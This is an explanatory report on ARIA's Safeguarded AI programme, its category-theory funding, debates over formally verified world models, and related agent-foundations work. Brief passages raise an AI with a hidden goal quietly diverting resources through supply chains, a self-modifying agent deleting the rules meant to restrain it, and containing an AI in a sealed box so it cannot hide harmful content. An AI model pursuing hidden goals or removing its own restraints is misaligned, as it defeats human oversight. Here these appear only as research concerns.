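ARIA wants its 22 theory teams to produce a single dissertation-length document that defines the programme's languages. Myers's project at Topos's UK arm develops DOTS for this purpose. Capucci's paper with Myers connects DOTS with Capucci's own project on specifications.

At the University of Birmingham, Mirco Giacobbe works on certificates for systems that involve chance. His project uses supermartingales, which act as risk scores. Every state gets a score of at least 0, and any state in which the system has failed gets at least 1. As a rule, the average score after the next step can't be higher than the current score. If the system starts with a score of 0.003, the probability that it ever fails is at most 0.003. A failure probability of 0.01 would eventually raise the average score to at least 0.01, but under the rule the average can't rise above 0.003.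 A neural network can learn the scores, and the checker then only needs to confirm that they obey the rule. Capucci and Myers hope to extend their own method to certificates of this kind.

Vanessa Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", came from the AI safety community and is now closed. Kosoy had previously worked on decisions under Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a bag contains 100 balls, of which at least 30 are red and at least 50 are black, and we know nothing about the other 20. The chance of drawing a red ball is somewhere between 30% and 50%. A cautious checker would accept that the chance is at most 55%, but not that it is at most 40%. According to the 2024 plan, Kosoy and a co-author, motivated entirely by AI safety, arrived at much the same mathematical structure for such cases as a group of computer scientists did.

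Of these four projects, only Myers's and Capucci's draw on categorical cybernetics, and they use its lenses and its ideas about control much more than its theories of learning or games. DOTS is broader than the field because it also covers systems that don't have a forward and a backward direction. Sam Staton's project at Oxford is on categorical probability, a different branch of category theory. The 2024 plan included open games among the modelling languages that the programme hoped to unify, but none of the 22 projects has games in its title.

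### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Suppose the water tank has passed every check and then a pipe bursts, draining 20 litres a minute. The level drops below 10 litres in three minutes. The proof was correct, but it covered only cases where demand never exceeds 5 litres.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) thinks this is a general problem. Proofs work on systems whose rules we know completely, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson was puzzled that leading supporters of formal verification had mostly dismissed them.

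Dalrymple and colleagues had discussed the objection three months earlier. They argued that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a design that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and each step takes a minute, the guarantee is 99.4% for an hour but only about 36% for a week. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in 52 million. This is an honest way to report uncertainty, but it's hard to see how anyone could establish such a small error for a model of a hospital or an economy.

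They also argue that an AI could only be very dangerous if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate knowledge of the world. If so, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but an AI's knowledge could be spread across billions of weights, and the programme needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand.

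Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to rely on.

Some of the disagreement was about what the supporters were promising. Dickson wrote that they expected proofs of a 0% failure rate, and Martinez Suñe replied that the approach allows for a known, limited probability of harm. Replying in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, someone who appears to be the co-author Steve Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points. But he thought past experience was a poor guide, because he expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI with much better mathematical skills.

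Another co-author answered the critics at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the discussion moved to the more difficult question of how much a model should allow for. When people can't model something precisely, they can use a sound over-approximation, which is a model that allows for more than could really happen. But a very cautious model may make every design fail. If we allow the residents of the flats to draw up to 1,000 litres a minute, no controller can pass, but a limit of 5 would leave a burst pipe outside the model.

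One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which a proof that an AI won't manipulate people would need. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as able to behave in any of a set of ways. But if that set includes being talked into anything, the model may rule out every useful AI that communicates with people. This seems to me the strongest of the objections, and better category theory wouldn't remove it, because combining models correctly with DOTS doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

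Another critic, also replying to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, approved of monitoring a system while it runs but thought it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The burst pipe example suggests that monitoring can be useful even with a guarantee. The guarantee holds only while demand stays below 5 litres, and a monitor can detect when demand reaches that limit and trigger a switch to the backup controller. Monitoring helps less when there is no sign that the model is wrong until disaster happens.

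Biology is an especially hard case. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even perfect physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. One of their proposals, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, is much easier. Its designers would have to prove only that the machine refuses particular sequences, which wouldn't require a theory of disease. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to exclude.

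Formal verification has its best record in software, where the program is itself a mathematical object and the model can match it very closely. ARIA cites a DARPA project in which verified components on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

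Safeguarded AI now starts with cybersecurity, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. He doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself, because he expects developers who build only verified tools to lose out to those who build generally capable AI.

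## How did Safeguarded AI's support for category theorists change from 2024 to 2026?

In 2024 ARIA shared a few million pounds among 22 theory teams, about half of them working on category theory. By mid-2026 it was concentrating on a small group around Topos and spending much larger sums on software and cybersecurity. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024, and ARIA plans to finish it at the end of 2027.

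### The first round

ARIA (2024) set aside £3.5 million, about 6% of the programme's budget, for the first call, which was for theory. Its tender notice allowed 12 months for the work. If the 22 projects used all the money, the average grant was about £159,000, but the sizes varied a lot. ARIA (2024) lists two individual researchers who received £51,560 and £67,750 for a year's work, whereas the grant to Topos's UK arm was worth £475,146 by the end of 2025.

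ARIA hasn't published how much of its funding went to category theory. Baez named nine category theory projects in February 2025, and two more on ARIA's list clearly belong with them: Paweł Sobociński's on string diagrams, which show processes as boxes joined by wires, and Nicola Gambino's on profunctors, which generalise functors. If all eleven received the average grant, the total would be £1.75 million, but the true figure could be well above or below that.

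Funding for the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) is harder to trace. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists payments to it of £28,827 in February 2025 and £29,242 in March. ARIA lists only payments above £25,000, so there may have been smaller ones. GLAIVE isn't among the recipients listed for the first half of 2026. Teams working on applications got more than most theorists. In early 2025, for example, ARIA awarded the University of York £460,329 for 15 months.

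Outsiders can't easily get the missing information. ARIA's *Reporting and policies* confirms that the agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, although it publishes its larger contracts and payments every quarter.

### The £18 million that went elsewhere

The largest single award, £18 million, was meant for machine learning. In April 2025, ARIA planned to give it to one non-profit organisation to develop AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools (ARIA, 2025). Up to five teams would first spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

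In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described how the plan ended. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not reject every team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that he could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

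Dalrymple's reason was that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same thing. He now thought commercial models would soon acquire, without ARIA's help, many of the skills he needed.

A test that ARIA later cited provides some evidence for this. Off-the-shelf models had to write programs and prove them correct, and they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. But models might find it harder to work in a new categorical language with few examples to learn from.

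ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling, the part of the programme that includes the theory. The toolkit had been mainly for controllers of physical systems, but Dalrymple now wanted it to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well. He hoped that AI companies would use the open-source tools to train their models, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary test.

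### What happened to the theory teams

Most of the theorists did not benefit from the extra money for tooling. About 60 people from the programme met in Edinburgh in November 2025, a week before ARIA published the interview with Dalrymple. Baez was staying nearby and wrote about the changes in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). Under the original plan, David Jaz Myers of Topos's UK arm would have combined all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. But Dalrymple had recently cut all but a few teams off from the main project, and they could now do whatever they wanted. Three parts remained:

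- a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory, which Baez thought Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build
- DOTS, Myers's framework for building systems out of smaller ones
- example applications, including Jade Master's work on coloured Petri nets, in which the tokens that move around the diagram carry data

The categorical core has much the same aim as GLAIVE's project, but neither of the two builders Baez named is from GLAIVE.

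Baez apologised for any errors, since he hadn't spoken to enough of the people involved. "Cut off" may also overstate what happened. In August 2026 ARIA still marked 15 of the 22 theory projects as active, including eight of the 11 on category theory. GLAIVE's was one of the three category theory projects that had closed. Most of the released teams therefore seem to have kept their grants and lost only their part in the common design.

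Topos did much better. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March shows one increase in its UK grant, and ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June shows another, along with increases for three other organisations:

| Recipient | Value before the 2026 increases | Value by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topos Research UK | £475,146 | £1,925,340 |
| Topos Institute (US) | £617,188 | £994,002 |
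| HASH | £818,134 | £6,508,662 |
| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | £4,915,284 |

ARIA doesn't name the programme behind these increases, but it is very likely Safeguarded AI. HASH is a software start-up that leads the programme's work on how people and AI systems write and check models together. Ink & Switch is a research lab that specialises in software for editing shared data, which the toolkit needs.

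ARIA was still funding category theory, but it was spending more on building software. The two Topos bodies now have about £2.9 million between them, almost as much as the whole first theory round. They received about a fifth of the £9.2 million in increases, while HASH alone received more than three times their share.

### A new director and a new target

In April 2026, Dalrymple announced that he was stepping down as director. He became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him. ARIA promised that the change would not affect the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. Ammann also comes from the AI safety community, where she founded Principles of Intelligence, the fellowship organisation previously called PIBBSS.

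ARIA had meanwhile dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems. The existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions, but ARIA would prioritise cybersecurity.

Ammann explained the new direction in a thesis published in May 2026. The programme had originally set out to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees. By 2026, ARIA thought a timely international consensus had become less likely. It had also hoped companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, but this proved wrong. It decided to help society withstand powerful AI instead.

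The original plan was to use mathematical proofs to protect the world from a powerful AI, whereas the new plan might use them to show that a firewall has no exploitable flaws. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall in November 2025, to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. Proving things about a firewall is much easier than modelling a hospital or an economy, and the result could be useful sooner, but a verified firewall doesn't control the AI systems that attack it.

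On 20 May, ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, almost six times the size of the first theory round. ARIA wanted to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software components and prove them secure. A separate "red team" would try to break them. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams would build for six weeks, the red team would attack for one week, and the blue teams would then choose a new target. The work must end by November 2027.

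The timetable relies on AI to do most of the proving. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a team of four would verify about 1,700 lines in 15 months.

ARIA's main examples in the call, such as seL4, come from mainstream software verification, and a team could win without using any category theory. In early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners and was still inviting proposals from blue teams.

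### Dalrymple's change of mind

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said that in 2022 he had estimated the technology would take five to ten years. He had also assumed that governments would require every developer with enough computing power to use it or something equivalent.

He no longer thinks such an agreement is possible. He was particularly influenced by a report that China had a crash programme to make its own advanced chip-making machines, which would end its dependence on the Dutch company ASML. He argues that whether or not the programme works, the prospect of success gives China a reason not to slow down, which leaves its rivals little reason to slow down either.

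Dalrymple still thinks the original method could work for narrow tasks. He would keep a powerful AI in a sealed system and give it only problems with exactly one correct answer. If someone asks for the smallest prime number above 100, the AI can answer 101 or refuse, but it can't hide anything harmful in its choice of answer. It could if someone asked for a good business plan, because it would have many answers to choose from. He guesses that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough.

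He now places his hopes mainly in the AI systems themselves. He expects some to be dangerous and many more to be good, and wants the good ones to use proofs to show each other that their work is reliable, so that together they could defend against the dangerous ones. He puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, largely because he found that recent models gave wise answers to his questions. He admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else.

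This is a weaker argument for the programme than the one he started with. If most powerful AI systems will be good, mathematical guarantees are still helpful but less essential. If they won't be, the coalition he describes may never form. Ammann's thesis doesn't depend on his optimism. ARIA still wants tools that people can use without blindly trusting the AI, though it acknowledges that the tools' value will depend partly on the models' reliability.

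### What the programme has delivered

Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were supposed to finish a 300-page account of the theory by September 2026. In July, Dalrymple still expected them to publish it in September. It doesn't appear to have come out by early December, although some of the ideas are in papers that Myers has written with Libkind and Capucci. A few months' delay would be normal for a document that long, but the programmers need a settled theory to implement and have only a year left.

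Dalrymple said that the programme had mostly funded theory so far, and that nobody could yet "go and play with" a tool for modelling the world. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, as the programme finishes.

The main new software is Kolm, a database for very large proofs. It is supposed to let many AI systems work on the same proof at once and to check each addition as it arrives. If the database contains 10,000 proved theorems and someone adds another, it needs to check only the new one. The developers also want Kolm to accept proofs that Lean has checked. Dalrymple said in July that the code was on GitHub but at a very early stage.

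The software available from HASH is more finished. Its Petrinaut lets people draw and simulate Petri nets in a web browser, and HASH's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says that this work feeds into the programme's toolkit. The company has also released a database for complex networks of facts and a shared vocabulary for exchanging data. HASH had been building much of this for its own products for years, so it isn't clear how much of it ARIA's money produced. It is also unclear how much ARIA's money contributed to CatColab, Topos's modelling website, which has had several other funders.

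### After 2027

ARIA hasn't settled who will look after the tools when the programme ends. Ammann's thesis lists maintenance, documentation, standards and a community of contributors among the open questions. An open-source proof system without these supports can quickly become unusable, because the software around it keeps changing.

ARIA does not appear to have promised any theory team money beyond 2027, but some may become available. In mid-2026 it was planning a £10 million rolling call for Safeguarded AI and another of its programmes, Scaling Trust. The estimated duration was 48 months from December 2026, so some projects could continue until late 2030. ARIA warns that such plans may change.

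Many of the university researchers have other work to return to. Topos's UK arm is more vulnerable, because it started in 2024 and grew largely on public money. GLAIVE already has other backing for its project on automated mathematics.

### Should category theorists take the money?

Some category theorists had doubts about this work from the start. In February 2025 Baez wrote that his colleagues were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". He kept away because he dislikes fashionable subjects and thought AI was mainly making rich and powerful people more so. He had no particular objection to Safeguarded AI, and in the comments on his post he was glad Britain was funding it and thought good mathematicians would improve its chances. But he was pessimistic about AI safety in general, because companies and governments seemed to care more about speed.

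Nine months later, Baez found it funny that the project was using so much mathematics he had helped invent while he was not involved. The Edinburgh meeting was ten minutes' walk away, but he was happier watching. He was going to talk to Myers the next day, but Myers wanted to hear about Baez's newer interest, particle physics.

Tom Leinster, a category theorist at the University of Edinburgh, distrusted ARIA itself. In a comment on Baez's post, he complained that its emails were full of "management-speak and buzzwords" and never explained plainly what ARIA did. He thought it had links to the military and intelligence world, and had read that it was trying to be a British version of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He asked David Corfield, a philosopher with a grant from the programme, what ARIA was like to work with.

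Corfield replied that it had largely been "great fun". He had met many people who thought in categorical terms, learned new mathematics from them and still had time for his own work on the philosopher Charles Peirce. He had seen nothing troublesome and considered the goal worthy. His reply is useful evidence about daily life in the programme, but he didn't address the comparison with DARPA, and a researcher on the theory side wouldn't necessarily know what the tools might later be used for.

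That comparison has since become stronger. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive after Leinster wrote, once ran the DARPA project that ARIA now holds up as a model for its cybersecurity work, which included verified software for helicopters. Still, ARIA belongs to the science ministry, not the defence ministry, and its stated aims are defensive. British money may even have made Topos less dependent on the military, since the Pentagon had previously provided nearly all of its government funding.

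Julian Rohrhuber made a broader argument on a mailing list for category theorists, and Baez reposted it with permission. Rohrhuber cited a paper in which the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway compared today's cryptographers with nuclear physicists after the Second World War. Some of those physicists campaigned against the weapons their science had made possible, and Rogaway thought cryptographers had a similar responsibility. Rohrhuber extended this to category theorists. The question wasn't new to the field, since Alexander Grothendieck, one of the most important category theorists, had been a pacifist and left his research institute. Almost all mathematics arguably has military uses, but Rohrhuber thought the case of AI was more concrete because countries are already in "an arms race of sorts".

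Rohrhuber didn't accuse Safeguarded AI of building weapons, and a tool for finding mistakes in software is very different from a weapon. But ARIA wants the toolkit to be open source, so its developers won't be able to choose who uses it. The same proof could help protect a water system or a military drone from attackers.

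## What use has AI safety research made of this work so far?

Outside Safeguarded AI, safety researchers have made little use of these institutions' work. Some researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, use category theory, but not always the kind developed at Topos or Strathclyde. The CyberCat Institute and Toby Smithe have each proposed a way to make AI safer, but no one seems to have published a test of either.

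In the March 2026 Category Theory Zulip thread *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a user asked who was applying category theory to AI alignment (Moby-Dick, 2026). John Baez replied that most people working on both AI safety and category theory were involved in Safeguarded AI, though he said the project was "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". Its aim is to let people tell an AI exactly what they want and check that it does exactly that.

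Jonty Male replied that agent foundations was also using more and more tools from applied category theory, and linked to a paper being discussed at a conference that week. The conference was almost certainly the one in Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, held in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March with room for about 35 people. Iliad's advertised topics included decision theory, causality and abstractions, but not category theory.

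### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who spoke at the 2021 summit, published *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* in 2020. He objected to the usual picture of an agent as a box with fixed inputs and outputs, because a real agent is part of the world it acts on and people can draw the line between the two in many places. A Cartesian frame is one way of drawing it. It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options.

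In Garrabrant's first example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and the environment "decides" the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Has umbrella, raining | Has umbrella, sunny |
| No umbrella | No umbrella, raining | No umbrella, sunny |

An agent can ensure something if at least one row makes it true in every column, and can prevent it if at least one row makes it false in every column. It controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent, so this agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can prevent itself from getting wet by taking the umbrella, but it can't ensure that it gets wet, because the sun may shine.

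Garrabrant defines observation by the options an agent has, without mentioning sensors. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first in the rain and the second in the sun. The agent in the table can't observe whether it is raining, but it could if we added the rows "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it's sunny".

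One consequence is that no agent can both observe and control the same thing. If an agent that controls whether it has an umbrella could also observe whether it has one, it would need an option to "go without an umbrella if I have one, and take one if I don't", which is impossible. Garrabrant thought this hinted at a definition of time, since whatever an agent observes must in some sense come before whatever it controls.

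Garrabrant himself points out a stranger consequence. In another example, a meteor may destroy the earth before the agent is born. Under the definition, the agent can observe whether the meteor strikes, because nothing it chooses would make a difference if the meteor struck.

The category theory comes in when we compare frames. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, wrote an introduction for philosophers, with a driver who chooses between two roads. The numbers show how much she likes each result. The country road is a later discovery:

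| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An arrow from one frame to another has a function g that maps the first agent's options to the second agent's, and a function h that maps the second environment's options to the first's. For any option a of the first agent and any option f of the second environment, a combined with h(f) must give the same world as g(a) combined with f. An arrow runs from the driver's old frame to her new one, sending each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no arrow back, because the country road gives a 6 and the old frame has no 6. Roughly, an arrow shows that the second agent can do whatever the first can.

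This is a restricted kind of lens, in which the backward part ignores the forward input and the two parts must satisfy the matching condition. But Garrabrant didn't get it from categorical cybernetics. He and his co-authors note that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had studied since the 1970s. The only visible link with the institutions is that Garrabrant thanks Edward Kmett, who sat on Topos's first board, for helpful conversations.

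Garrabrant hoped that a decent-sized group of safety researchers would come to use frames as readily as the older picture of an agent, but that doesn't seem to have happened. Dozens of forum posts link to his introduction, but many belong to the same series. *Higher Dimension Cartesian Objects and Aligning Tiling* extends the tables to more than two agents, using mathematics its author calls "incredibly messy". *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses frames to describe worlds with several optimisers. Ben Pace gave the introduction a score of +9 in the forum's review of 2020, mainly because it captured something he found philosophically important.

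Frames also describe only what an agent could do. Garrabrant deliberately left out what it will do or should do, which a safety researcher would want to know.

### Does a good controller contain a model of its world?

The paper that Male linked to, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), has much closer ties to the institutions. It takes up an old slogan from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Safety researchers have an interest in whether this is true, because if any AI that reliably achieves its goals must contain a model of the world, they could hope to find that model and examine it.

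The answer depends on what a model is. Suppose a machine goes through four phases in a fixed order and pushes a platform left or right in each one. A controller uses feedback to bring the platform to the centre, and after that it only has to alternate its own pushes:

| Machine's phase | Machine pushes | Controller pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Right |
| B | Right | Left |
| C | Left | Right |
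| D | Right | Left |

Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map μ from the states of one system to the states of a simpler one. Every state of the simpler system must correspond to at least one state of the original. The result must also be the same whether μ is applied before or after an update, so μ(u(s)) = v(μ(s)) for every state s, where u updates the original and v updates the model. Here μ sends A and C to "push right", and B and D to "push left", so when the machine moves from A to B, the controller moves from "push right" to "push left".

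They then prove that a controller is a model in this sense if:

- the environment runs by itself, whatever the controller does
- from any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches an acceptable state and stays within the acceptable states from then on
- once it is there, the controller no longer reacts to what it is controlling

Under these conditions, the controller models the whole system, including itself. To conclude that it models only the environment, as the older theorem does, they need a fourth condition, that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They consider this a strong assumption and hard to justify in practice.

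The second half of the paper connects this with beliefs. Someone who knows only that the controller is pushing right can infer that the machine is in phase A or C. One step later, they can infer that it is in B or D. Baltieri and colleagues prove that updating sets of possibilities like this is a special case of Bayesian filtering, the standard way to track something hidden that changes over time. They believe this result is the first formal link between what control theorists mean by a model and what Bayesians mean by one.

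They openly acknowledge that the case is simple. The "beliefs" never overlap or respond to an observation. The model also exists only in an outside observer's description of the controller, so the theorem doesn't identify any mechanism inside the controller.

The conditions exclude most of the systems that safety researchers worry about. Even the thermostat that keeps a room between 18 and 22 degrees fails the third condition, because it has to keep reacting to the temperature. A chatbot fails it too, because it has to read each new message. The definition also allows models that contain no information. If a room stays at the right temperature by itself, a controller permanently switched off counts as a model of the room with one state, which corresponds to the belief that anything possible may be happening.

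This work takes its definition of a map between systems from the categorical systems theory of David Jaz Myers, who now works at Topos's UK arm. ARIA paid for Matteo Capucci's part in the work, and the other three researchers had money from the John Templeton Foundation and a Japanese research programme. All four also worked on a sequel, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), with the same three backers. ARIA therefore partly funded the best example of uptake in agent foundations, which is about control theory and cognitive science more than AI safety.

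Male also mentioned natural latents, which are part of John Wentworth's work on abstraction, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's approach to uncertainty. Both came from the safety community.

### Many companies, one adviser

The CyberCat Institute made its main proposal on AI risk in *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (December 2023), which is about companies that hand their economic decisions to AI. Economists usually treat companies as separate decision-makers. If companies all buy pricing software from one supplier, or all ask the same language model, their decisions may look independent when they are not.

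For example, suppose ten manufacturers each choose a supplier, and each has a 1% chance of picking one that will go bankrupt. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten pick a bad supplier is one in 10²⁰. If all ten follow the same program, it is 1%. The average number of bad choices is 0.1 in both cases, so a regulator who checked the manufacturers one at a time would see no difference.

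The institute also discusses an AI with a hidden goal. Such an AI could do obvious damage by causing a recession, but the institute thinks quietly diverting resources over many years would be much worse. Supply chains are complicated enough to hide this. Even when they were far simpler, the American government secretly bought what it needed for the first nuclear weapons.

The institute wanted to simulate these situations and give regulators evidence. Its Open Game Engine was a sensible starting point because users can change how a player makes decisions without rebuilding the game. In 2023, a player could be an ordinary optimiser or a Q-learning program. The institute had not yet added players that consult a language model, but it planned to and expected this to be easy.

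Researchers outside the institute found in 2020 that simple Q-learning programs can learn to charge more than the competitive equilibrium price without being told to collude. The institute's post reports that this depends heavily on how the programs are trained, and that the effect disappears when they learn independently in simulated markets. If this holds up, a regulator might ask how companies train their pricing software as well as what prices it sets. The post gives no data, so other researchers can't use it to check the finding.

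There is little sign of follow-up work. The CyberCat Institute lists only one later post under supply chains, from April 2024. Newer posts on its blog cover topics such as reinforcement learning and what makes an economic model useful, and none of the summaries mentions a simulation with language models. No outside group appears to have tested the proposal.

The study of how AI agents interact has become more popular. In January 2026, a major AI conference hosted a workshop on the subject, *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory* (FAST). The workshop's organisers warned that developers who study agents one at a time will seriously underestimate the risks. They also thought it unclear how well existing theories apply to AI agents, a question CyberCat's simulations could have helped to answer.

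Two posts on the CyberCat Institute's site present ideas closer to the design of AI itself. One proposes neural networks with "invariant preferences", which would seek or avoid certain states of the world whatever they learned. The other describes work with Smithe on active inference and ends by proposing how to build artificial general intelligence. Many safety researchers would not count that proposal as a contribution to safety.

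### Structured active inference

Smithe was one of the Topos Institute's first researchers and later joined the AI company VERSES. The institute hosted a workshop on active inference and category theory, whose participants included Smithe and David Spivak. Emmett Shear, a technology entrepreneur who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, paid for the workshop. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024), which followed from Smithe's interest in agents, lists only VERSES as a source of financial support.

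In active inference, an agent has a generative model that predicts what it will observe after each action. Smithe adds a controller that takes in those observations and chooses the next action. Because each one's output is the other's input, the connected pair needs no outside input, and the agent can run it forward to plan.

The safety argument starts from the interface between an agent and its environment. In earlier versions of the theory, every action is always available. Smithe instead uses Spivak's polynomial functors, which let the available actions depend on the situation. For example, if a file is closed, an agent can only open it, but once the file is open, the agent can read, write or close it. The polynomial for this interface is y + y³, where each term represents a state of the file and the exponent is the number of actions available in that state.

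With four actions, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences of three. If the file starts closed, only seven of them make sense, such as "open, read, close". A program can check a plan for sequences that don't make sense before the agent acts.

This is a useful but weak form of safety. "Open, write, close" passes the check even if the agent is overwriting a hospital's records. To prevent that, Smithe wants to express goals and limits as logical statements, and let an agent pursue a goal only after someone has certified that it is safe within stated bounds. He cites the original plan for Safeguarded AI here. But he only sketches the logic and refers readers to a textbook, which they would themselves have to translate into the language of systems.

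Smithe's framework also allows "manager" agents that direct others, and "meta-agents" that change their own structure. The user who started the Zulip thread worried about this kind of self-change, because an AI that can rewrite its own code could delete the rules meant to restrain it. Smithe doesn't prove that a limit would survive such a change.

Smithe described the paper as an announcement of work in progress, with a full version to follow soon. Eight months later, in a comment on Baez's survey of category theorists in AI, he listed it as "a fairly neat story about what an 'agent' is". The full version doesn't appear to have come out. David Corfield used the short paper and the sequel by Virgo and colleagues as starting points for a Topos seminar in Oxford on 5 March 2026, *Oxford Seminar / Categorical systems theory* (Corfield, 2026). Nobody seems to have built one of Smithe's agents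 and tested whether it is safer.

### Is a new vocabulary worth having?

A sceptic could say that this work mostly restates known ideas in new terms. Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, the internal model principle dates from the 1970s, and Smithe recovers existing kinds of active inference as special cases. None of it has visibly changed how developers train, test or oversee AI systems. Of the work covered here, only CyberCat's pricing experiments involved training programs and observing their behaviour, and those programs were very simple.

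Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild reply that new areas of research often open up once people have the words for them. For instance, a company's departments are subagents of the company, and frames let us ask which departments most need to share the company's goals. Garrabrant's work gives this reply some support. Seven months after the introduction to frames, he published finite factored sets, a theory of causation that he presented at the 2021 summit. The theory gave a new result, although category theory wasn't the reason it worked.

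Baltieri and colleagues provide a better example for category theorists. They restated an old theorem to separate the part that needs three assumptions from the part that needs a fourth, which they found hard to defend. Their result is a reason to be more careful about quoting the slogan about good regulators as a fact about AI. It helps correct an argument, but it doesn't give anyone a way to inspect or control an AI.

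The reply also depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Male described agent foundations as taking a "longer-timeframe view". Definitions that become useful after 20 years would be a good result in most of mathematics, but too late for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. People who expect slower progress, or who think nobody can control an advanced AI without first understanding what an agent is, have more reason to be patient.

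Some newer work aims at today's systems. *Category theory for agent networks* (Baez, 2026) introduces a simple category-based language by William Waites, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, that connects several language models so that they can be played off against each other for more reliable results. A tutorial from outside the six organisations, given at ICML (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, presented category theory as an approach to trustworthy AI models. Waites's idea is the easier of the two to test, because anyone can give the same questions to a single model and to a network of models and count the mistakes.
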